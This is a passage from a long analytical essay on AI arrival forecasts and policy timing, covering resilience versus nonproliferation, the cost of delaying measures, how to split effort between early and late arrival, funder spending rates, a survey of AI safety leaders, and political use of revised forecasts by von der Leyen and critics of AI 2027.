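Despite their long timeline, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest now in **resilience**, the capacity of a society to limit harm and recover from it. Most of their proposals would help however AI develops. These include stronger democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for researchers. They also favour wide access to AI, including open models that anyone can download, so that defenders have the same tools as attackers. They accept that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed carefully and be ready to change course.

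They reject **nonproliferation**, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models. Controls on nuclear weapons can work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. If a government relies on limiting who has powerful AI, one stolen model or one cheaper training method could defeat its main defence. Its restrictions would also have to become harsher as the technology spread.

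The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, where he asks whether AI is a normal technology at all. According to the Knight Institute essay, a reply to him, he accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow but thinks its dangers are different. AI systems develop abilities that even their makers didn't expect, and in his view this justifies stopping companies from selling the most dangerous systems.

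In that reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede a limit to their argument for slow economic change. The argument depends on how long firms take to reorganise, but an attacker can use a dangerous model the day he gets it, without reorganising anything. A forecast that AI will transform the economy around 2060 therefore gives no assurance about cyberattacks in 2030.

They argue that resilience is still the answer. Software that searches automatically for security flaws has outperformed people for years. It has been free to download, but defenders gained more from it than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were protecting. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. They admit that the transition will not be smooth by default, that schools, hospitals and power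 grids are badly defended, and that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because getting many agencies to cooperate is harder than having one official sign an order to a few AI companies.

That admission weakens the proposal as an alternative to restriction. Resilience measures don't protect anyone unless someone pays for them, and securing every hospital's computers may take longer than passing a law about a handful of laboratories. But the admission also makes delay harder to defend, since work across thousands of organisations is slow and has to begin early even if human-level AI is decades away.

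The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a more basic objection. It forecasts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments from slow adoption no longer matter. If that forecast is right, much of the resilience work would arrive too late, and open models would have spread the abilities that governments needed to contain. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI isn't normal just because its effects begin gradually. Its author still suspects that the policy conclusions are correct, because it would be reckless to slow down defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

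The choice between these views depends heavily on where the danger comes from. If many people misuse AI in many ways, spreading defences widely makes sense. If the danger is one system that nobody can control, patched hospital computers might slow it down but would not stop it. Some measures are useful against both dangers, though few are ideal for both. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is the two camps' joint account of what they agree on. Kapoor and his co-authors all support measures including transparency from developers, independent audits, government capacity to track AI progress and a ban on letting AI control critical systems by itself. People who expect superintelligence within a decade and people who doubt the concept altogether would both start these measures now.

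### What a five-year delay costs

By the lead-time rule, a five-year measure started at the end of 2026 is late if human-level AI arrives within five years, and one started at the end of 2031 is late if it arrives within ten. The delay therefore adds

P(T ≤ 10) − P(T ≤ 5) = P(5 < T ≤ 10)

to the chance of being unready. With *s* = 1, the results are:

| Median | Unready if started now | Unready if started in five years | Cost of waiting |
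|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 59% | 82% | 23 points |
| 2033 | 37% | 64% | 27 points |
| 2036 | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
| 2060 | 3% | 11% | 8 points |

Moving the median from 2036 to 2033 changes the risk of waiting by less than two points, so an official who would have accepted that risk before the shift has little reason to reject it afterwards. This supports the claim in *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that most changes in the forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong project. A larger difference does matter. The risk of waiting is about two thirds lower with a 2060 median than with a 2030 median, though it doesn't disappear.

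The delay does less harm with a 2030 median than with a 2033 median because it matters only if an immediate start would have been in time. With a 2030 median, AI arrives within five years in 59% of futures, and a five-year measure is then late whatever the government does. In more than half of the other 41%, the delay makes the measure late. Among futures in which an immediate start would have succeeded, the share in which the delay makes the measure late is 43% with a 2033 median, 34% with a 2036 median and 9% with a 2060 median. The low figure for 2030 doesn't justify waiting, because a five-year measure would probably be late even if it started immediately, and the government needs something faster.

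Waiting adds the most risk when the median is about seven years away (√(5 × 10) ≈ 7.1), because the share of the forecast that falls between the two opening dates is then largest, at a little over a quarter. A shift between the 2033 and 2036 medians makes so little difference because both lie close to this peak, where the curve is nearly flat.

### When waiting pays

Let *B* be the benefit of having the measure ready before AI arrives, and *G* everything the government gains by starting five years later. Waiting is the better choice if

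G > P(5 < T ≤ 10) × B

Suppose a testing office costs $100 million a year, and the only gain from waiting five years to open it is the $500 million saved. With a 2060 median forecast for human-level AI, waiting is better if a timely office would be worth less than about $6 billion. With a 2033 median, the threshold is about $1.8 billion. An office that lowered the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 billion, so it should start now even if human-level AI is expected in 2060.

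Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this kind of calculation. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no precise model of how one would happen. Published estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost to a restriction either, or say whether it would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

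They are right that *B* is mostly guesswork, and the one-in-a-thousand figure above is invented. But the formula is still useful in reverse. An official who cannot say what a testing office is worth may still be confident that it is worth more than $6 billion, or less. An official who refuses to estimate still has to decide, because a government that does nothing for five years has acted as if the expected loss were small. They recommend preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions prove wrong. A testing office meets that standard more easily than a ban on open models, so on this question their method and the calculation support the same conclusion.

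Better design is a more serious reason to wait than saving money. It only pays off if the later measure is ready in time, so it has to make up for the futures in which the measure comes too late. The required improvement is P(*T* > 5) / P(*T* > 10) − 1:

| Median | How much better the later measure must be |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 129% |
| 2033 | 75% |
| 2036 | 51% |
| 2060 | 9% |

A rule certain to suit the AI that arrives is 25% better than a rule with an 80% chance of suiting it. On these numbers, and ignoring cost, the government should wait if its median forecast is 2060 and write the rule now if its median is 2036 or earlier. This is the best argument for waiting that a mid-century forecast provides. A three-year shift can still matter, since a redesign that made a measure 60% better would justify waiting with a 2036 median but not with a 2033 median.

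The case for waiting is weakest in assuming that we would learn much in five years. If human-level AI is still 34 years away, research done before 2031 may reveal very little about its form, just as research on the leading systems of 1992 revealed little about ChatGPT. A government may also not have to choose between waiting and starting now. If the office spends its first three years hiring staff and securing legal powers, it can design the tests later without losing time.

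### What would change the answer

The result for 2060 depends on the spread. A five-year delay adds less than one point when *s* = 0.5 and 11 points when *s* = 1.5. Waiting therefore makes almost no difference for someone who is confident that human-level AI will arrive close to 2060, but few forecasters have been that confident. For the forecaster in the earlier example, who was unsure whether today's methods are enough, the delay adds about nine points even though her overall median is about 2060.

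A narrow forecast also makes small shifts in a near median matter more. With *s* = 0.5, waiting adds 42 points if the median is 2036 and 51 if it is 2033. The same happens with quick measures, as delaying a one-year measure by five years adds 29 points with a 2036 median and 41 with a 2033 median. In practice, the government has less reason to schedule such a long delay for a quick measure, because it can watch how AI develops and still act within a year.

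The case for starting now is stronger if a measure also helps before human-level AI arrives. The formula includes only a measure's effects at arrival, but testers can find faults in the models of 2030, and better-defended hospitals will suffer less from ordinary criminals. But a measure that did harm in the meantime, for instance by keeping useful medical software off the market, would make waiting more attractive.

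Repeated delays also add more risk than a single delay suggests. Suppose a government with a median forecast of 2060 waits until 2031, sees no human-level AI and applies the same reasoning again. The second five-year delay adds about ten percentage points to the chance that AI arrives before the measure is ready, as do further delays in 2036 and 2041. None of these decisions looks reckless on its own, but together they postpone the start to the end of 2046 and raise that chance, as estimated today, from 3% to 38%.

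If the government waited for clear signs that AI was approaching human level, it would still have time for measures that take a few months, but it may not have time for those that take years. In the earlier example of a capability trigger, the warning lasted only 19 to 32 months, so a testing office that needed five years to set up would open between two and three and a half years too late.

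## Should effort be aimed at early or late arrival?

A government can prepare for several AI arrival dates at once, but a researcher has only one career and a foundation has a limited budget, so they have to decide which dates to prepare for most. The most likely dates are not always the best choice, because the same work may do far more good if AI arrives at another time. A three-year change in the median forecast should change the decision only for people who already found the choice close.

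**Leverage** is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives in a given period. The value of aiming at a period is the leverage there multiplied by the probability that AI arrives then. Suppose a foundation can spend a million dollars either on emergency plans, which help only if human-level AI arrives within five years, or on training students, who help only if it arrives later. The foundation puts the chance of early arrival at 25%. If the plans would do four times as much good given early arrival as the students would given late arrival, the plans are worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the students 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the plans are the better purchase even though the foundation will probably never need them.

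### When a later median changes the choice

Let *p* be the chance of arrival within five years, and let *L* be the leverage of early-aimed work if AI arrives early, divided by the leverage of late-aimed work if it arrives late. Aiming early is better if

p × L > 1 − p, or L > (1 − p) / p

The lognormal model with *s* = 1 gives these thresholds:

| Median | Chance within 5 years | Aim early if *L* is above |
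|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 59% | 0.7 |
| 2033 | 37% | 1.7 |
| 2036 | 24% | 3.1 |
| 2060 | 3% | 35 |

Moving the median from 2033 to 2036 changes the better choice only for someone whose *L* is between about 1.7 and 3.1. Above that range, aiming early is better with either median, and below it, aiming late is better. With a median of 2060, early-aimed work needs a very large advantage to be the better choice.

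The range depends on the forecast's spread, *s*. It runs from 3 to 11 when *s* = 0.5, but only from 1.4 to 2.1 when *s* = 1.5. People with broad forecasts therefore have less reason to change direction when their median moves.

The test also assumes that work aimed at one period is useless in the other. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks work aimed at early arrival usually keeps much of its value if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI arrives early. If the first kind keeps half its value and the second a fifth, the range narrows to between about 1.0 and 1.3. One critic thinks work aimed at early arrival may do harm, because Anthropic and other companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing AI forward.

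### What gives work more leverage

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney observes that forecasters have spent far more effort estimating the probability of each timeline than estimating how much people can achieve in it. He collects reasons for focusing on early arrival and reasons for focusing on late arrival.

If AI arrives early, governments and other newcomers have less time to take up the problem, so each person already working on it makes up a larger share of the total effort. Researchers can also predict the circumstances of an early arrival better, because they know roughly which companies would build the AI, what methods they would use and which politicians would be in office.

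Late arrival gives people time to become more senior. It also suits projects whose steps must happen in order, such as some international agreements, and projects that grow by recruiting people who recruit others. People who think the current US administration is unlikely to accept AI safety rules may have better prospects under a later one.

Two of Delaney's reasons favor different targets, depending on how dangerous AI is. If the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, which favors focusing on that case. If the risk is very high, humanity may have a real chance mostly in futures where AI arrives late.

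Two people who agree that early arrival is more dangerous can still disagree about which case to work on, because the effect of extra effort can depend on how likely success already is. Suppose the chance of success, *P*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. A little more effort then raises *P* in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest at 50%. If humanity has a 50% chance of success with early arrival and 95% with late arrival, extra effort raises *P* about five times as much in the early case. If the chances are 10% and 50%, it raises *P* nearly three times as much in the late case.

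The argument Delaney finds most relevant is that work for early arrival has to happen now, while people can do much of the work for late arrival later. This is a good reason to tilt this year's effort toward early arrival without committing a whole career to it. The argument applies least to building a research field or a movement, since nobody can compress twenty years of growth into the last two.

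### What success would be worth

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) questions the common view that effort matters most if AI arrives soon. It compares leverage in three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

In the 2027 scenario, one of the current leading American companies probably builds the decisive AI, in a world much like today's. Safety organisations may be rich from investments in AI companies but won't have time to spend most of the money well. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and firms and governments have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, leaving more time to react.

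Forethought distinguishes preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, from improving the future if no takeover occurs. The value of each kind of work is a product:

- preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- improving the future = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Avoiding an AI takeover is worth less if a dictator or a pandemic then ruins the future, but arguments for aiming early usually consider only the reduction in takeover risk. Late arrival gives institutions more time to prepare for those other dangers, though it also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen first. It gives China more time to catch up too, which Forethought considers a loss because it thinks an authoritarian government is more likely to concentrate power.

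Mia and Will estimated the value of the future, which they treated as the chance of meeting four conditions. They estimated the chance of meeting each condition assuming that no takeover occurs and the earlier conditions hold. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources.

| Condition | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
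|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Some people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain fairly over their values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| All four | 21% / 27% / 16% | 4.4% / 6.8% / 4.2% |

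Both estimators rate the 2035 scenario highest. According to the note, avoiding a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in that scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55% to 90% more than in the 2045 one. The 90% figure seems to come from an arithmetic error, because it uses 14% as the product of Mia's 2045 estimates, which multiply to 16%. With the error corrected, the advantage of 2035 over 2045 is about 60% to 75%, and the ranking stays the same.

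Most of the differences come from the last two conditions, which are also the hardest to estimate. Mia calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure of his number for the last one. Their judgement of China also matters. Mia gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of an overwhelming lead over its rivals in the three scenarios, and thinks such a lead would result in extreme concentration of power about half the time. She puts that risk at 22%, 10% and 7% for an American lead. A reader who saw less difference between the two countries would have less reason to object to late arrival.

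This value can change the result of the flip test. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points if AI arrives in 2027 and by one point if it arrives in 2035. Her work looks twice as effective in the early case, which is enough to favor aiming early if the median is 2033. Adjusting for the value of success lowers that ratio from 2 to between 1.3 and 1.6, so she should aim late whether the median is 2033 or 2036. Comparing 2027 with 2045 would give the opposite correction, because both estimators rate success in 2045 no higher than success in 2027.

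Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve enough to justify focusing on arrival in 2027. Funders probably can't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. With more time, they can build organisations gradually and perhaps pay for AI systems to do safety research. Forethought therefore recommends that people working to prevent AI takeover concentrate on arrival in two to ten years, with direct work aimed at the earlier part of that range and funding at the later part.

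For work that improves the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on scenarios where AI arrives more than ten years from now. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, and this work has no value if a takeover happens. But safety researchers may have more influence if AI arrives early, because they have unusually close ties to today's leading companies and would lose much of their influence if governments or Chinese firms took over AI development. Forethought cannot tell whether this work would achieve more with early or late arrival.

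Mia and Will had expected late arrival to have the most valuable future, but changed their minds while making the note's estimates. They say 2027 could have ranked first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They consider the method more important than the numbers, which is the right way to use the note. It shows that high risk in an early scenario isn't enough to make that scenario the best target, but it can't establish which scenario is.

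### Planning around decisions

The arrival date may also be the wrong thing to plan around, because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI years before it and others years after. One proposal is to estimate when those decisions will happen and then weight each period by leverage. The result is a Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage (DIAL) distribution. An example uses shares that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation:

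| Period | Share of decision importance | Relative leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

To get the last column, multiply each share by its leverage and scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, she would achieve the same amount either way.

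Decision importance gives her 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 units without the degree and 1.4 × 45 = 63 with it, so the degree is slightly better. Adjusting for leverage gives her about 87 units without it and 61 with it. She should start work at once, because the degree would take her away during the two years when her work would matter most.

The leverage figures are crude estimates adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a funder's internal 2024 survey, and the proposal says they may be totally wrong. But the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the factor being as high as three. If the degree doubled her effectiveness, however, even a factor of three would only make the two options equal.

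With the same leverage figures, the degree would become worthwhile only if the share of important decisions made before 2029 fell from 15% to about 7%, with the difference moving to 2029–2036. A small revision of her forecast wouldn't be a good reason to enrol.

### An older theory of timing

Philosophers studied this problem when human-level AI seemed much further away. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when to do different kinds of work to reduce risks that could destroy humanity's future. He assumed most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years off.

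Ord's main reason to postpone specific research was nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what form a distant problem will take. A researcher might spend ten years on the wrong kind of AI, or solve something that others would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Other work gains from an early start. Education and changing a movement's direction both help more the sooner they happen. Growing a movement can help most, since an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord also mentioned research whose stages must be done in order, though he was least sure how much this mattered. He recommended a decade or so of setting direction, building skills and recruiting, followed by more direct research. Some early research would still be useful for winning academic respect and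 keeping a movement alive.

The value of recruiting depends heavily on the arrival date. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a group would be 1.6 to 3 times its original size after five years and 7 to 87 times after twenty. Recruiting is therefore a weak plan for arrival in 2031, but it could be an excellent one for arrival in 2046 if the growth continues and the recruits stay committed.

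Ord later added a reason for early research that Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that a problem that arrives early will have received less work in total, so each extra hour adds more to the chance of solving it. He compares AI that arrives "soon", within twenty years, with AI that arrives in twenty to seventy years.

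His first model assumes that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the problem's difficulty. Each doubling of the resources spent on it then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will ever receive. With S for soon and L for later, *p* for probability and *n* for how relevant today's work is, the comparison is

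value of soon work / value of later work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

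Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that today's work attracts more work, so effort on each problem grows in proportion to the work already done. In this model, the ratio of past work on the two problems replaces the last two factors. The median estimate of that ratio was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and took them as weak support for more work on early arrival.

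The individual estimates varied widely, with the ratio of resources alone ranging from 1.4 to 30. Combining the most extreme answers in the first model would give results from about 0.1 to 150, so the models are much more useful for identifying which estimates to debate than for deciding whether to aim effort at early or late arrival.

Forecasts have since changed the first factor. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of arrival within twenty years, ignoring arrival after seventy years. The second model would favour work on early arrival once that chance passed 25%. Even with a 2060 median, the lognormal model gives a ratio of about 0.64, or a 39% chance, when the twenty years are counted from the end of 2026. If the other estimates from 2015 still held, both models would now favour work on arrival within twenty years. They probably don't all hold, since far more people now work on AI safety.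 But someone with a mid-century forecast can no longer assume that early arrival is too unlikely to deserve much effort.

### Dividing the effort

The flip test sends all the effort to one side, which makes sense only for a small amount that doesn't change how much the next hour or dollar achieves. For a whole field or a large funder, the first million dollars spent on a scenario usually does more good than the hundredth. Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of effort adds the same amount gives a simple rule for this case. The best share for early arrival is

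share = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

| Leverage advantage, *L* | 2033 median | 2036 median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 24% |
| 2 | 54% | 39% |
| 3 | 64% | 49% |
| 5 | 74% | 62% |

With *L* = 2, if the median moved from 2033 to 2036, a funder would move its entire budget from early to late arrival under the all-or-nothing test, but only 15 percentage points of it under the sharing rule. A funder who kept the old division would lose only about as much as it would from a 4% budget cut. Closing a project and dismissing its staff could easily waste more than that.

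The shares apply to everyone's effort combined, so a person joining the field can work entirely on early or late arrival, preferably whichever has less than its proper share. Delaney suggests that people already in leading AI companies and key government posts specialise more in very early arrival, and that school pupils specialise in later dates, even if they all have the same forecast.

Nobody seems to know how effort is currently divided between early and late arrival. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord urges governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival. But he suspects that the communities already working on AI risk have hedged so much that they may be betting on early arrival. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work for early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but still called for a balanced portfolio.

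His own career shows what a long-term project can achieve. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. Someone looking for a project that would have an effect within three years would probably not have chosen this one. But few new organisations grow so well, so the example is a better guide to the possible results of patience than to the usual ones.

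### How fast to spend

Funders can also hedge by choosing when to spend. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). Their model treats all the money committed to AI safety as belonging to one funder. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending bring diminishing returns, and influence can become more expensive as competitors arrive.

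Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. A computer then finds the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. These are the approximate shares of capital the model recommends spending each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
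|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table. In the medium case, the best plan outperformed spending a steady 4% a year by 39% with a 2030 median and by 12% with a 2050 median.

A change in the median arrival date affects the best rate most when arrival is near. In the medium case, moving the median from 2030 to 2040 cuts the best rate by 18 percentage points, or about 1.8 points a year. Moving the median from 2040 to 2050 cuts the rate by only two more points. The model starts in 2022, so its 2030 median was eight years away, comparable to a median of 2034 or 2035 today.

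A harder problem can favor either faster spending or saving, depending on how soon AI arrives. If AI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of solving a hard problem. If AI is further off, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, where spending makes a real difference. Under the model, saving for a late date is only occasionally the better strategy when the median arrival date is early.

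The direction of these results is more credible than the percentages. A reviewer who studies similar problems objected that real funders respond to one another, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve. He also found errors that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a clear warning depended on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending, but Cook had not yet checked the other errors. The model also handles outside research poorly, which is a serious gap if AI arrives late, because governments and companies may be doing most of the research by then.

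Another objection is that a funder may run out of good projects. The model assumes that the next-best projects are always only slightly worse, but if they are actually useless or harmful, spending faster won't help. More money also does little when too few people can lead projects.

### What AI safety leaders would fund

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers collected in February 2026 from 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk. In notes they wrote for the meeting, participants broadly agreed that a lack of talent, rather than of funding, was holding AI safety back.

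The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Some said their dates would have been earlier if the definition had excluded physical jobs.

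Those two medians imply a spread of about 0.8 and roughly a one in three chance of AGI within five years. By the flip test, a typical respondent should aim at early arrival if effort there has about twice the leverage of effort aimed at late arrival. Reasonable people disagree about whether it does, so it isn't surprising that the respondents disagreed.

The survey also asked whether the field should give more or less to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The risk of people using AI to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spent on it. Work to improve the long-term future scored +0.51. Takeover by AI itself scored −0.14, but respondents whose median forecast was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on it, while those with later medians leaned substantially towards spending less.

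The split fits Forethought's advice to focus on preventing takeover if AI is near and on improving the future if it is further away. But the split doesn't show that expected arrival dates caused the preferences. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to see a higher risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might want more work on takeover whatever the date.

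Respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. They may still have thought it important, since the question was about additional resources and technical research may already receive more.

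Critics in the comments noted that the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow intellectual circle, and that some had read essays promoting work on human power grabs before answering. The allocation question was also ambiguous. Respondents who imagined a growing budget could ask for more of everything, while those who imagined a fixed one had to cut something. The slightly negative score for AI takeover may partly reflect how many people assumed a fixed budget.

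## How have changed forecasts been used in political argument?

Politicians and commentators have mostly cited changed forecasts to support positions they already held. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used a much earlier date for human-like AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget. In Washington, people who had never believed AGI was near cited a later date as proof that they had been right. In both cases, the milestone being forecast changed as people repeated the claim.

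### Von der Leyen's two dates

On 20 May 2025 von der Leyen complained to the EU's annual budget conference that the Union could hardly react to events, because it had committed 90% of its budget from the start, on plans drawn up in 2019 and 2020, and had kept less than 4% flexible. She gave AI as one example, before turning to floods and heatwaves. When those plans were drawn up, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

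She named no source for either date, and no major survey has asked when AI will "approach human reasoning". The 2050 date matches the forecast that the most-cited AI authors gave Müller and Bostrom in 2012–13, but nothing comparable supports "next year". In the newest ESPAI results available in May 2025, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, and respondents gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

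The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out where the line came from. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually produced statements by three executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. "Next year" was close to Anthropic's forecast. Redwood Research recounts that Anthropic had told the White House in March 2025 to expect AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027.

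On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (count from MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025)). The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces much of the letter. The signatories called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also wanted the Commission to check such claims in future and to seek impartial evidence.

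A Commission spokesperson replied that it was "not predicting human-level AI next year", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The Commission meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts suggested and that planning should stay flexible. This is fair on a strict reading of the original sentence, because AI can approach human reasoning without reaching it, but few people read it that way. MLex summarised it as a claim that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, and an admirer of the speech posted it under the headline *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*.

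The scientists had good reason to object to basing an official expectation on the forecasts of three executives who sell AI or the chips it runs on. The wording "we expect" also hid where the expectation came from. But a forecaster's financial interest doesn't make the forecast false, and researchers with no such interest had also moved their dates earlier.

Von der Leyen could have made a better argument from the surveys. Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 figures puts the chance of HLMI by 2031 at 20%, and 2031 is about halfway through the EU's 2028–2034 budget. A one in five chance is a stronger reason to keep money uncommitted than a firm prediction would be, because a government that knows what is coming can budget for it.

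It is harder to show that the date influenced any decision. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the signatories, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation already costs taxpayers money. They cite an AI tool for the Commission's staff, at about €7 million over three years, and a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These examples show that the Commission is keen on AI, but a government that expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity might also build data centres.

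The Commission's legislative record suggests that its officials did not truly expect human-like reasoning in 2026. In the same month as the letter, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, by more than a year. It had practical reasons, including the missing standards, but officials who expected human-like reasoning that soon would probably have looked for a stopgap before proposing such a long delay.

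### The revised dates of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* had unusually prominent readers for a forecasting exercise, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When its authors moved their dates later around the turn of 2026, newspapers reported the change. One Guardian report, reprinted by other papers, appeared in Ireland under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The death of humanity by mid-2030 was one possible ending of the scenario, but the authors had never forecast a date for it.

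They had revised their forecasts of what AI would be able to do. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AGI, which the group equates with TED-AI, the system that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks:

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years later |
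| Eli Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years later |

When a forecast gives only a year, the shifts are calculated from the middle of that year, which is also the group's practice. Lifland's date for automated coding, a separate and earlier milestone, moved from 2030 to early 2032, even though the group had switched to a definition that was slightly easier to meet.

Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was. They compared 2027, the authors' single most likely year at publication, with the later dates from the group's new model. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's 2035 suggests a delay of eight years, more than twice as long as either man's actual revision. The revision was also small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier one. His median fell from roughly 2070 in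 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, a drop of about 43 years, and by January 2026 it had risen by about four years.

Critics used the news at once. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy and should reconsider it. He also wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". He had earlier called such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, a charge similar to the one the scientists made against von der Leyen's sources.

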